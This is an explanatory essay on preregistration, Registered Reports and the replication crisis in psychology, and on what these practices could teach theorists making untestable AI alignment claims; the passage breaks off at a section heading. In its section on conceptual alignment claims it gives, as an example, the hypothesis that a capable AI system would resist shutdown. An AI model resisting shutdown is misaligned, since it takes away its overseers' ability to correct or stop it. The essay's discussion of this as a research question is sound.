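# What preregistration in psychology teaches about committing theoretical AI alignment research to predictions

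## The replication crisis and the idea of preregistration

Preregistration is the practice of writing down a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, with a time stamp, before anyone has seen the data. Psychologists adopted it in the 2010s, after attempts to repeat published experiments failed far more often than readers of the journals had reason to expect. It is one form of advance commitment, which means publicly stating a claim, and what would count for or against it, before anyone knows the outcome. In AI alignment, the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, the outcome lies much further off than the end of an experiment. Whether alignment theorists can borrow anything from preregistration depends first on what problems psychologists were trying to fix.

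### How the crisis came to light

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* on whether people can sense the future. In the first experiment in *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), 100 students each guessed 36 times which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. The students were right 53.1% of the time with erotic pictures and 49.8% of the time with all other pictures, compared with the 50% expected from blind guessing. The nine experiments had more than 1,000 participants in total, and eight gave statistically significant results. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if one at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect (written p < 0.05).

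Hardly anyone believed Bem's evidence for precognition. Other researchers repeated his experiments and found nothing, and Bem replied with a pooled analysis of 90 studies that he took to support him. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018) describes how uncomfortable it was that a careful scientist had gathered a large body of evidence for something plainly false. If the field's methods could produce such evidence for precognition, they could produce it for any hypothesis.

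Other shocks followed within months. Diederik Stapel, a prolific Dutch social psychologist, confessed to decades of fabricating data. The committees that investigated him also found problems in studies he had not invented. One study's dataset included only four items from a six-item questionnaire, and another study omitted a different two items from the same questionnaire. Neither study mentioned the omission. In 2012 a Belgian-led team failed to reproduce a famous finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate, then wrote to colleagues urging systematic replications.

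*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) gave the first large estimate of how often psychology findings replicate. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading journals, in most cases the last experiment in the article. They used the original materials where they could get them, showed their plans to the original researchers, and publicly registered each protocol before running the study. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies and 36% of the replications. The average effect fell by about half, from a correlation of 0.403 to 0.197, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The replicating teams judged that they had reproduced the original result in 39% of cases.

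The newest figures come from SCORE, which involved 865 researchers and was funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its replication arm, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026), retested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Overall, 49.3% of the papers replicated, as did 49.0% of the 58 psychology papers. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. The replications were large enough that the great majority should have succeeded if the original estimates had been accurate.

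| | Open Science Collaboration | Tyner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Year of report | 2015 | 2026 |
| Sample | 100 psychology studies from 2008 | 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, 2009–2018 |
| Significant in the replication | 36% | 49.3% (psychology alone: 49.0%) |
| Typical correlation, original and replication | 0.403 and 0.197 (means) | 0.25 and 0.10 (medians) |

The two projects sampled different journals in different ways, and Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year of publication within their own sample, so the rise from 36% to 49% doesn't show that replication improved. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria, and the rate ranged from 28.6% under the strictest to 74.8% under the most lenient. The most lenient criterion pools the new data with the original data, so the original result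 counts as part of the evidence for itself. A single failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was false, since the second study can miss a real effect by chance or differ from the first in some way nobody noticed. In both projects the effects were half their published size or less, and none of these cautions undermines that finding.

### How flexible analysis produces false positives

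A false positive is a result that indicates an effect where none exists. With the 5% threshold, researchers testing a false hypothesis should get one about one time in twenty. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed how easily the rate climbs far above that. The researchers had 20 undergraduates listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then asked for their birth dates. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The participants were real, the statistics were legitimate and every reported number was true, but the write-up left out the other things the researchers had tried.

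Simmons and colleagues used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices in collecting, analysing and reporting data that a researcher can make after seeing how they affect the result. Many of these choices have no single right answer. In about 30 articles that measured reaction times, they found that some researchers discarded responses as "too fast" below 100 milliseconds, and others below 150, 200 or 300. The cut-offs for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these is defensible, so a researcher who hopes for a particular answer can in good conscience choose the cut-off that favours it.

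To measure the damage, they simulated 15,000 experiments. Each had two groups of 20 observations drawn from the same distribution, so every significant difference was a false positive. They then allowed an imaginary researcher four common liberties, alone and in combination.

| What the researcher may do | False positives at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Run one planned test | 5% |
| A: Measure two related outcomes, test each and their average | 9.5% |
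| B: Test, and if nothing shows, add 10 observations per group and test again | 7.7% |
| C: Control for gender, or look for an interaction with gender | 11.7% |
| D: Run three conditions and report any pair, or all three | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| A, B, C and D | 60.7% |

In the simulations, a researcher who takes all four liberties finds an effect about 61% of the time when none exists. The simulations don't show how many researchers behave this way, but surveys from the same period suggest that the liberties were common. In one survey, about 65% of psychologists admitted to having left out an outcome measure when reporting a study, and about 70% admitted to having looked at the results before deciding whether to collect more data. In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) count themselves among the researchers who knew of such habits.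 They write that people had thought of these habits as wrong in the way that jaywalking is wrong, but the simulations showed that they were closer to bank robbery.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the rise. If there is no real effect, one test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If a researcher runs *k* independent tests, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

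1 − 0.95^*k*

For *k* = 1 this gives 5%, for *k* = 5 it gives 22.6%, and for *k* = 20 it gives 64.2%.

Analyses in a real study are not independent, because they use the same people. If one group happens to include people with better memories, it will do better on every memory measure, so the tests will tend to err together. The formula therefore overstates the risk of a false positive. Liberty A in the table involves three tests, which would give a rate of 14.3% if they were independent, but the simulation gave 9.5%. The gap is wider when a researcher tests repeatedly while collecting data. Simmons and colleagues also simulated a researcher who starts testing at 10 observations per group and tests again after each additional observation per group, up to 50. The formula predicts a rate of about 88% for these 41 tests, but the simulated rate was 22%, because each test shares nearly all its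 data with the one before. The simulated rate is still more than four times the 5% the researcher would report.

The formula can understate the risk of a false positive because it counts only the tests a researcher runs. A researcher who studies the data first and then tests only the comparison that looks promising has run one test but chosen it from many. Readers cannot work out the right value of *k* from the finished article, and often the author cannot either.

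Reasonable analysts do disagree about the same data. In another arm of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% pointed the opposite way. Only 34% came within a narrow margin of the original estimate. These analysts had no stake in the answer, so the spread of their results gives some idea of how much room an author with a stake would have to choose an analysis that gives the result they want.

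The simulation also bears on an older puzzle. For decades, most psychology experiments used samples too small to detect the effects they were looking for, so most should have failed, yet almost all the published ones had worked. The traditional explanation was that researchers left failed studies unpublished. Nelson and colleagues think this is mostly wrong, because it assumes that researchers give up on a study after one negative analysis, when people who believe in a hypothesis go back to the data and try another. On this view, the missing failures are mostly failed analyses of studies that were published. Tyner and colleagues put the share of significant results in the journals at about 90% in a sample of 200 papers. That figure is consistent with both explanations, so the case for the newer one rests on the surveys and on a plausible account of how researchers act. Publishing the failures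 would be enough if whole studies were going missing, but if the problem lies inside the published ones, something has to stop researchers from changing the analysis as the data come in.

### The terms, in one invented study

Suppose a psychologist gives 80 students either peppermint tea or hot water and then has them memorise a list of words. The recurring terms in this debate all describe things that could happen next.

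- Publication bias is the greater chance of publication for a study whose result supports its hypothesis (a positive result). The tea makes no difference, two journals turn the paper down, and another laboratory's luckier tea study goes into print.
- P-hacking is the use of researcher degrees of freedom, knowingly or not, to reach a statistically significant result. Recall after five minutes shows nothing, so she tries recall after an hour, leaves out the slow readers, and reports the version with p = 0.04.
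- HARKing, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", is presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if one had held it before. She notices that the tea helped only students who had slept badly, and writes an introduction predicting that tea helps the tired.
- Confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis by a plan fixed beforehand. She decided before the first cup to compare the average number of words recalled after five minutes, and she reports that comparison whatever it gives.
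- Exploratory analysis looks for patterns without such a plan. She searches the data by age, sleep and time of day, finds the pattern among poor sleepers, and reports it as an idea for the next study.

A HARKed finding, which is presented as a prediction although the hypothesis came after the results, can come from the same calculation on the same data as an exploratory finding. Only the label differs, and readers rely on it to know whether the data on poor sleepers are evidence for the hypothesis or suggested it.

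### What a preregistration contains

In 2011, Simmons and colleagues asked authors to disclose every variable and every condition, and to report results with and without any excluded data. They did not propose preregistration, but one of their six requirements applied before the study began. Before collecting any data, authors had to choose a rule for when to stop, even one as arbitrary as stopping at 100 observations or at the end of the semester. Preregistration extends that requirement to the whole study.

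The Open Science Framework, a free online repository that opened in 2012, has the most detailed of the early general-purpose forms. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020) describes its 26 questions. The psychologist with the tea would begin with her research question and her hypothesis, including its direction (tea drinkers will recall more words, not just a different number). Her sampling plan gives the number of students, the reason for that number, the rule for stopping data collection, and whether any data already exist. She then lists what she will manipulate and measure, and explains how she will combine any measurements into one score. In the design section, she describes how she will assign students to tea or water and who will know which cup is which. The analysis plan, the longest part, names the statistical model, any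 transformation of the data, the threshold for calling a result significant, the grounds for excluding a participant and the treatment of missing answers. She can also add planned explorations and the computer code for the analysis.

Bakker and colleagues want more from a preregistration than a completed form. It should be specific, covering every phase of the work; precise, so that each step can be read only one way; and exhaustive, ruling out any other steps. Their example of a failure is a plan to use a well-known self-esteem scale, which leaves the researcher free to drop items or total them in whatever way gives the result she wants. A plan that met the standard would specify how she will administer the items, score each one and handle blanks, and would rule out any other procedure.

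When the plan is complete, she deposits it in the repository, which stamps it with the date, and only then makes the tea. She may keep the plan private for a time. In the article she reports every analysis she planned, marks the unplanned ones as exploratory, and discloses each deviation, meaning any difference between the registered plan and what she did or reported. Deviating is not wrong in itself, since students drop out and a measure can prove useless. The textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports* describes the purpose as making departures visible without rigidly constraining the study. A reader who compares the plan with the article can judge how hard a test the hypothesis faced.

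### How a Registered Report passes through review

With an ordinary preregistration, the editor and reviewers still see the results before they accept or reject the article, and can still prefer a positive one. A Registered Report is a journal article whose plan is peer-reviewed and accepted before the results exist.

1. The authors submit the introduction, the methods and the analysis plan, with a justification of the sample size and rules for excluding data. They have collected nothing yet.
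2. In the first stage of review, the reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the design can answer it. They can ask for changes at a point when changes are still possible.
3. If the plan satisfies them, the editor grants in-principle acceptance: the journal's promise to publish the article whatever the results, provided the authors carry out the approved plan.
4. The authors run the study and write up the planned analyses. Anything else they found goes into a separate section of exploratory results.
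5. In the second stage, the reviewers check that the authors did what they had promised and that the conclusions follow from the data. They may not withdraw the acceptance because the result is dull, or because they have since thought of further demands.

The two practices also differ in who examines the plan. Often nobody reviews a plain preregistration before the data come in, so a researcher can register a vague or bad plan. In the first stage of a Registered Report, reviewers critique the plan, and they have a reason to be strict because their journal will have to publish the outcome. However, a plain preregistration, if the researcher makes it public, leaves a record of a study that never reaches a journal, whereas the approved plan of a Registered Report may stay in the journal's files.

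### A short history of registration

Medical researchers, not psychologists, set up the first study registries in the 1960s to help doctors find patients for clinical trials (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019, *Registered reports*). From the mid-1980s, researchers who worried about unpublished negative trials saw a second use for registries. A 1997 US law required registration for trials under the Food and Drug Administration's authority, the general registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and in 2004 the editors of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. Early entries contained little detail by later standards, because a registry that exists to make trials findable does not need analysis plans.

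The practice of reviewing studies before seeing their results began in parapsychology. In his inaugural lecture at Utrecht in November 1974, the parapsychologist Martin Johnson proposed that experimenters should write their manuscript first, leaving out only the data and their interpretation, and should not begin the study until an editor had promised to publish it regardless of its outcome. With his colleague Sybo Schouten he founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which printed a similar policy from 1976 and published studies under it until 1993. Parapsychologists had faced accusations of selective reporting for years and had more reason than most to want a defence. Their version was loose, and as far as Wiseman and colleagues know, the editors kept no copies of the original plans, so nobody can now check how closely researchers followed them. Mainstream psychologists took no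 notice, although several psychologists, beginning with Robert Rosenthal in 1966, had suggested similar schemes. Some 35 years after the journal adopted its policy, a parapsychology article helped to convince them that they needed such a remedy.

The mainstream version of peer review before data collection dates from 2013, when Chris Chambers, who had joined the editorial board of *Cortex* the year before, persuaded the journal to adopt it. He and Marcus Munafò also published an open letter, signed by many psychologists, urging other journals to do the same, and by 2018 more than a hundred had. Preregistration without journal review grew faster because it takes less work. Bakker and colleagues count 38 preregistrations on the Open Science Framework in 2012 and 36,675 by the end of 2019, across all the disciplines that use the site. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*,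 Maziarz (2026), a philosopher who doubts that it will, notes that prominent journals in psychology and economics now require preregistration.

### Conceptual alignment claims

A conceptual alignment claim is a claim about how advanced AI systems will behave, or how people can make them safe, that rests mainly on argument rather than experiment. One example is the claim that a sufficiently capable system would resist shutdown whatever goal its developers gave it. Such claims are hard to check because they concern systems more capable than any that exist, so no laboratory can yet run the deciding test. Meanwhile, their defenders can adjust what the claims mean as each new system appears, much as a psychologist who hasn't preregistered her hypothesis can change it to fit her results.

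## The case for committing in advance

Defenders of preregistration agree that it makes a result more credible but, as Maziarz observes, disagree about why. Some of their reasons apply only to studies that test a hypothesis, and some depend on registering the plan early. These differences affect how much of the practice could carry over to claims that nobody can test yet.

### Four justifications

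The best-known reason to commit in advance comes from Brian Nosek and colleagues, who wrote in 2018 of a "preregistration revolution". People are bad at remembering what they expected before they knew the answer. A researcher who notices a pattern in her data soon thinks of an explanation, and may sincerely believe she had it all along. Nosek and colleagues call such an explanation a postdiction. They warn, in a passage quoted in Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* (2024), that people who mistake postdictions for predictions come to believe they have evidence when they have none. A dated plan lets readers tell the two apart. Choi, a philosopher of science, adds that p-hacking and HARKing are essentially the same practice, since in both a researcher fits a claim to the data and then presents it as a prediction.

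According to Maziarz, Tom Hardwicke and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers are more concerned with the bias behind p-hacking. A researcher who has to choose her analysis before the data exist can't favour the one that gives the answer she wants, because she doesn't know which one that is. Readers can also see from the public plan how much freedom she kept, and adjust their confidence in her result. Even a plan that fixes the rules for excluding participants but leaves the statistical model open removes some of the room for bias.

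Daniel Lakens describes the goal of preregistration as letting others evaluate how capable a test was of falsifying a prediction, in a definition quoted by one of his critics, Rubin (2025). On this view, preregistration exposes a test to criticism but doesn't improve it. Lakens and his colleagues therefore reserve the word for a complete plan that researchers can show they wrote without access to the data. They see no reason to preregister exploratory work, and recommend an open lab notebook for it, a running log of what the researchers looked at and when. They think anyone who claims to have tested a hypothesis owes other scientists the means to check how hard the test was, and they rest their case on this obligation rather than on measured benefits.

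Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier (2023), in *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?*, disagree with Lakens about exploration. They hold that preregistration should reduce readers' uncertainty about the procedure that produced a result, whatever that procedure was. Suppose a researcher registers a plan to search 40 variables with specified code and report the strongest relation. Although she has predicted nothing, readers can work out how often such a search would turn up something by chance. If she had searched without a plan, they could only guess how long she had looked.

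### The sharpshooter and the severe test

In 1866 the logician John Venn told a story about a man who showed off a small chalk target on a door, with a bullet hole through its centre. The man truthfully said that he had fired from a hundred yards away, but he had aimed only at the door and had drawn the target around the hole afterwards.

The man who draws his target around the bullet holes may be an excellent shot, but a hopeless one who managed to hit the door could have produced the same display, so onlookers can't judge his aim from it. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false and probably pass if it were true. If the man had drawn the target first, in front of a witness, a poor shot would very likely have missed it. The target must also be small enough for a poor shot to miss, so a circle as wide as the door wouldn't test his aim even if he drew it first.

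Researchers usually make smaller changes to their plans after seeing the data. Suppose a team tests whether fish oil protects people against air pollution and plans a two-sided test, which would detect either benefit or harm. The result is p = 0.08. The team then switches to a one-sided test, which would detect only benefit, and reports p = 0.04. A team that switches whenever it helps doubles its rate of false positives from 5% to 10%, and readers cannot detect the switch from the article.

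Lakens takes the idea of severity from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026), she applies it to significance tests, where the severity with which an effect passes is the probability that the method would have produced a smaller difference if there were no effect. With p = 0.03 the severity is 0.97, but only if 0.03 is the true probability of getting such a result by chance. That condition fails when researchers search through several analyses. Mayo objects that researchers who work this way will often be wrong in the long run, and also that they have done a poor job of telling a real effect from a spurious one in the study at hand.

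### How much flexibility weakens a result

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this loss. It is the probability of an outcome if a claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival claim is true. Take a planned test with 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and a 5% rate of false positives. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of

0.80 / 0.05 = 16

Now take a researcher who uses all four liberties in the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, and so gets a positive result 61% of the time when the claim is false. The same liberties help her to find real effects, so suppose that she gets a positive result 95% of the time when the claim is true. Her likelihood ratio is

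0.95 / 0.61 ≈ 1.6

To see what this does to a reader's belief, start with a claim that has a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. The planned test turns odds of 1 to 4 into 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The flexible analysis turns them into about 0.39 to 1, or 28%. The same calculation for 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true, looks like this:

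| | Planned test | Flexible analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results from the 200 true hypotheses | 160 | 190 |
| Positive results from the 800 false hypotheses | 40 | 488 |
| All positive results | 200 | 678 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 80% | 28% |

The flexible researcher has more than three times as many findings to publish and catches more of the true effects, but she loses the ability to tell her true findings from the false ones. It would take seven positive results from independent flexible studies to outweigh one from a planned test. Smaller liberties do less harm: a researcher whose only liberty is measuring two related outcomes has a false-positive rate of 9.5% in the simulation. If her power stays at 80%, a positive result raises the probability that her hypothesis is true from 20% to about 68%.

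These calculations assume that the reader knows how flexible the researcher was, which the reader of an ordinary article does not. Peikert and colleagues calculate how much less convincing a positive result is without that knowledge. They take a claim with a prior probability of 10% and a study with 80% power. If readers know that the false-positive rate is 1%, a positive result raises the probability to 90%. The most sceptical reader they consider knows only that the rate is between 1% and 100% and treats every value in that range as equally likely. For that reader, the expected probability after a positive result is 22%. For a partly exploratory study with a false-positive rate of 20%, the corresponding figures are 31% for the informed reader and 15% for the sceptic. A clear record makes both kinds of study more convincing, though the exploratory one remains much less convincing than the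 other.

The sceptic's penalty arises because Peikert and colleagues assume that hidden choices can raise the false-positive rate above the stated figure but cannot lower it. Their sceptic therefore averages over rates with a mean of about 50%. If hidden choices were as likely to lower the rate as to raise it, there would be no penalty. The assumption is reasonable given what psychologists admit in surveys about their research habits, but few readers will be as suspicious as this sceptic.

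Preregistering a weak test does not make it stronger. In an example from Peikert and colleagues, ten students must form the number eight from five matches, and the hypothesis is that the puzzle requires insight. If the experimenter mentions Roman numerals and all ten then find the answer, VIII, the result supports the hypothesis, because a hint should not help everyone if insight is irrelevant. If she shows them the answer first, all ten will copy it whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the experiment would not test the hypothesis even if she preregistered every detail.

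### Prediction against accommodation

The justifications for committing in advance draw on an old question in the philosophy of science about whether a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. Philosophers call the second case "accommodation" and the view that prediction gives stronger support "predictivism".

There is a simple argument that it doesn't matter when a prediction was made. Whether a fact supports a theory depends on what the theory implies and what happened. In Bayes' rule, the probability of the evidence given the theory doesn't include a date. Physicists seem to agree in practice. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory of gravity couldn't explain. General relativity explained the shift, and physicists counted this as strong support for the theory.

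Most philosophers therefore now define prediction by whether the theorist used the fact, rather than by when the fact became known. Einstein apparently didn't use Mercury's orbit to construct his theory, so on this definition he predicted it. But Choi recounts a puzzle by Alan Musgrave which suggests that whether the theorist used the fact is irrelevant too. Two scientists arrive independently at the same theory, one by fitting it to two sets of data and the other by fitting it to only the first set. The second set then seems to support the theory only for the scientist who didn't use it, although both hold the same theory. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, notes that on the leading accounts of justification, how someone thought of a belief has no bearing on whether it is justified.

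At the other extreme, the philosopher Ronald Giere argued in the 1980s that facts built into a theory give it no support, because they could not have refuted it. Suppose a theory has predicted many facts and someone then adjusts it to fit one more. Dellsén points out that, on Giere's view, nothing supports the new version, because it was designed to fit everything, while the old version keeps all its support despite fitting the facts less well. Few philosophers now accept Giere's view, though Choi finds traces of it in the way Nosek and colleagues write about postdiction. The more common position is weak predictivism, which treats a successful prediction as a sign of some other virtue in the theory, though its defenders disagree about what that virtue is.

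John Worrall takes a somewhat stronger position. He thinks a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theory needed the fact to fill in one of its parts. The creationist Philip Gosse proposed that God had made a young Earth with the fossils already in the rocks. The fossils fit his theory, but only because he took that part of it from them, so they give no reason to believe in creation to anyone who didn't already. John Adams used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out that there must be another planet. The irregularities alone did little for Newton's theory, since Adams had added a planet to account for them, but the discovery of Neptune supported it strongly. An old fact can also support a theory strongly if the theory yields it without adjustment. If the planets circle the Sun, Earth must sometimes overtake Mars, and Mars will then seem to move backwards. Worrall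 counts this as real support for Copernicus, although astronomers already knew about the motion.

Patrick Maher thinks that successful prediction is evidence about the method behind a theory. In his example, someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets an irregular sequence. Peter predicts every toss correctly without seeing any of them, while Adel watches the tosses and writes them down. Both then say that the next toss will be heads. Their statements about the 100 tosses are identical, but anyone would rather bet on Peter, who evidently has some way of knowing how the coin will land. Marc Lange altered the example to show that this explanation is incomplete. If the coin had alternated between heads and tails, Adel's forecast would deserve as much trust as Peter's, because the pattern would give a reason to expect heads next.

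Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known facts, is risky because all data contain noise. A theory with enough adjustable parts can match the noise along with the pattern, and it will then do worse on new data. On their account, accommodation is a bad method only when researchers fail to guard against this. Researchers can greatly reduce the risk by penalising complicated models or holding back part of the data to check the result.

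Mayo reaches a similar conclusion by considering how severely a hypothesis has been tested. Suppose the police search a complete DNA database and find one match. The hypothesis that this person left the sample came entirely from the data, yet it has passed a severe test, because an innocent person's DNA would almost certainly not have matched. Mayo once identified the kind of car that had dented her Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. In both cases, a false hypothesis would very probably have failed to fit. A psychologist who tries one analysis after another until something is significant has not severely tested her hypothesis, because she would probably have found a significant result even if it were false.

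Mayo also points to a tension among supporters of preregistration. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable those data are under the rival hypotheses. On this view, a researcher's plans make no difference once the data are in. Wagenmakers, who recommends preregistration, wrote in 2007 that "a mathematical analysis" contradicts the feeling that stopping data collection when the result looks good is cheating. Mayo replies that the analysis relies on a measure of evidence that ignores how often a method misleads people.

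Much of this dispute depends on how much the reader can see. The ratios of 16 and 1.6 are also likelihood ratios, and they depend on the procedure because the evidence in that example is the report of a positive result. A reader who had every observation and knew of every analysis could calculate the ratio directly from the data, and a follower of the likelihood principle would then have no use for the plan. Journal readers rarely have all that information, so both camps have a reason to want a record of the plan.

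### What preregistration adds to a prediction

Choi argues that preregistration gives readers the information that each of these philosophers' accounts requires. If successful predictions matter because they reveal a reliable method, as Maher thinks, then readers also have to know about the failures, which journals tend to omit. A registry lists the forecasts before anyone knows which will succeed. If Lange is right that the pattern matters, readers need to know whether a researcher selected it from less orderly results. In Choi's example, a researcher reports 20 coin tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails, but the plan specified 35 tosses, and the researcher left out the 15 that broke the pattern.

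Worrall thought that in a mature science anyone can see which parts of a theory came from the data. Choi doubts this holds for social science and borrows an example from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken. A researcher expects Democrats to do better on a mathematics problem when it is about health care, and Republicans to do better when it is about the military. If the effect appears only in men, she can say men are more ideological, and if it appears only in women, she can say women are more sensitive to context. Either explanation would seem to follow from the theory, and only a plan written beforehand would show whether it did.

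Dellsén sees an advantage in fitting a hypothesis to existing data instead of making a prediction. A researcher who has staked her reputation on a prediction has a strong reason to tamper with the data, whereas one who fits her hypothesis afterward has little reason to, because she can accept whatever the data show. Choi answers that a registered plan leaves less room for manipulating the data and that a Registered Report removes the fear of rejection after a negative result. These safeguards work better against selective reporting than against fraud, because a researcher can still invent data that agree with her plan. Choi concedes that detecting such fraud depends on open data, which often accompany preregistration.

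Choi limits the philosophical argument by comparing preregistration to a machine for detecting fraudulent votes. People can have good reasons to want such a machine before they know whether anyone can build one that works.

### Rubin's objection

Mark Rubin, a psychologist, denies that readers need to know when a researcher formed a hypothesis. They can examine the argument for the hypothesis, the quality of the measures and the fit between the two. They can recognise poor reasoning even if the author has misled them about when the hypothesis was formed. As Maziarz reports the argument, researchers can show their integrity by other means. Rubin also thinks that a preregistration helps readers judge the severity of a test only if it allows no deviations. *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests* (Rubin and Donkin, 2022) goes further and lists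 advantages of working without a plan. The researcher is not tied to an analysis that turns out to be unsuitable, has less temptation to commit fraud, and can use better analyses that reviewers suggest.

Rubin is right that readers can judge for themselves how plausible a hypothesis was to begin with, regardless of when the researcher came up with it. They noticed that something was wrong with the finding that a Beatles song makes people younger because the hypothesis was absurd. But the calculation also includes the likelihood ratio, which depends on how easily the researcher could have found support for a false hypothesis. That depends on analyses that may not appear in the article. For example, a reader can judge whether peppermint tea might plausibly improve memory without knowing that the researcher tried five other memory tests.

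Even a complete list of the analyses a researcher ran may not be enough for readers to judge her result. Peikert and colleagues imagine a researcher who intends to try several analyses in turn, happens to succeed with the first, and accurately reports running only one. In their view, the relevant error rate is still the chance that any of the intended analyses would have succeeded, because she would have tried the others if the first had failed. Readers could know this only if they had a record of her intentions.

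Lakens and his colleagues add that Rubin and other critics have given no evidence that readers can detect this kind of bias from a finished article. Scientists behave as if it matters whether a prediction came before the results. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about prediction, describes a scientist who pretends to have predicted results she already had. People regard this as serious dishonesty, and one philosopher has compared it to fabricating data. Rubin could reply that they object only to the lie, but the scientist would gain nothing by lying if readers gave predictions no extra credit.

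The objection is strongest when readers can redo the analysis. If a researcher publishes all her data and every reasonable analysis leads to the same conclusion, it hardly matters which analysis she thought of first. But if the conclusion depends on the analysis, or readers see only part of what she measured, they need to know how she chose what to run and report.

### What depends on the date

A fact can support a claim whether or not the claim came first. Mercury's orbit supported general relativity because Einstein didn't adjust the theory to produce it, and a DNA match is good evidence even when it suggested the suspect. Here, an early date serves only to prove that the claim didn't draw on the data, because it was written down before they existed. Other people can check that date far more easily than they can check what a researcher was thinking. They don't need it if they can rule out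 the data's influence another way, for example because the data were locked in an archive.

The rest of the case depends on committing before the result is known. The restraint that Hardwicke and Wagenmakers value works only on someone who doesn't yet know the answer. A record of successes and failures is fair only if people enter their forecasts before they know which will succeed. Peikert and colleagues' argument requires researchers to set the procedure early, but not any particular hypothesis.

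AI alignment theorists often publish claims about systems that nobody has built, so their claims already predate any evidence from those systems. But a theorist who words a claim loosely can still decide after seeing the evidence which results support it, so theorists would also have to specify in advance which results would count as support.

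## The case that weak theory is the deeper problem

The arguments for advance commitment mostly concern the step from data to hypothesis, which covers questions like whether tea drinkers really recall more words and how hard the researcher searched before she found that they did. Some critics think psychologists have fixed that step but neglected the next one, from hypothesis to theory. They argue that if a theory is loose enough to fit any result, researchers learn little about it even when they know for certain whether the hypothesis is true.

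The complaint about weak theory is older than the replication crisis. In 1978 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that theories in psychology come and go, with little cumulative progress. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) argues that this is still true, and notes that more and more psychologists now speak of a "theory crisis".

### A good theory leaves little to register

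Aba Szollosi, Chris Donkin and five other mathematical psychologists, including Danielle Navarro and Richard Shiffrin, made the argument most bluntly in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), first titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best". They reject the strong claim that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the rise in false positives when researchers run many tests, and the weak claim that it nudges people to think harder about their theories. Wagenmakers went through the preprint sentence by sentence in *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*.

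1. Scientists make progress by finding errors in their theories and correcting them.
2. A statistical test helps them do this only if the statistical model matches the theory. In psychology the match is usually poor.
3. Running many tests is a problem only if researchers choose their comparisons more or less at random. A strong theory dictates which comparisons to make.
4. A weak theory leaves researchers guessing, and some guesses come true. Nobody should trust a lucky guess more because someone registered it.
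5. Writing a plan may make researchers think more, but it doesn't teach them how to improve a theory.

So preregistration adds little to a strong theory and doesn't fix a weak one. Szollosi and his co-authors also think it can do harm if journals and readers start to treat it as a mark of good science.

In *Arrested Theory Development* (2021), Szollosi and Donkin, two of the seven, say that a good theory explains what it is supposed to explain, agrees with other good theories, and is "hard to vary", meaning that nobody can easily adapt it to explain something else. Suppose the psychologist with the peppermint tea says that mint refreshes the mind. Her theory is easy to vary because she can adapt it to many different results. If the tea helps after five minutes, she can say that mint refreshes the mind at once. If it helps only after an hour, she can say that refreshment takes time, and if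 it helps only tired students, she can say that the others were already fresh. Szollosi and Donkin think that an abundance of such theories explains psychology's failed replications better than confusion between exploratory and confirmatory research does.

Donkin and Szollosi also argue, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, that an explanation can face a serious test without new data. A good explanation, they say, has implications beyond the result that prompted it, and researchers can check those against observations they already have. If existing data could never rule out an explanation, they argue, every field would have an unlimited supply of good ones, yet many advanced sciences have no theory that accounts for everything known.

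### How a weak chain blunts a test

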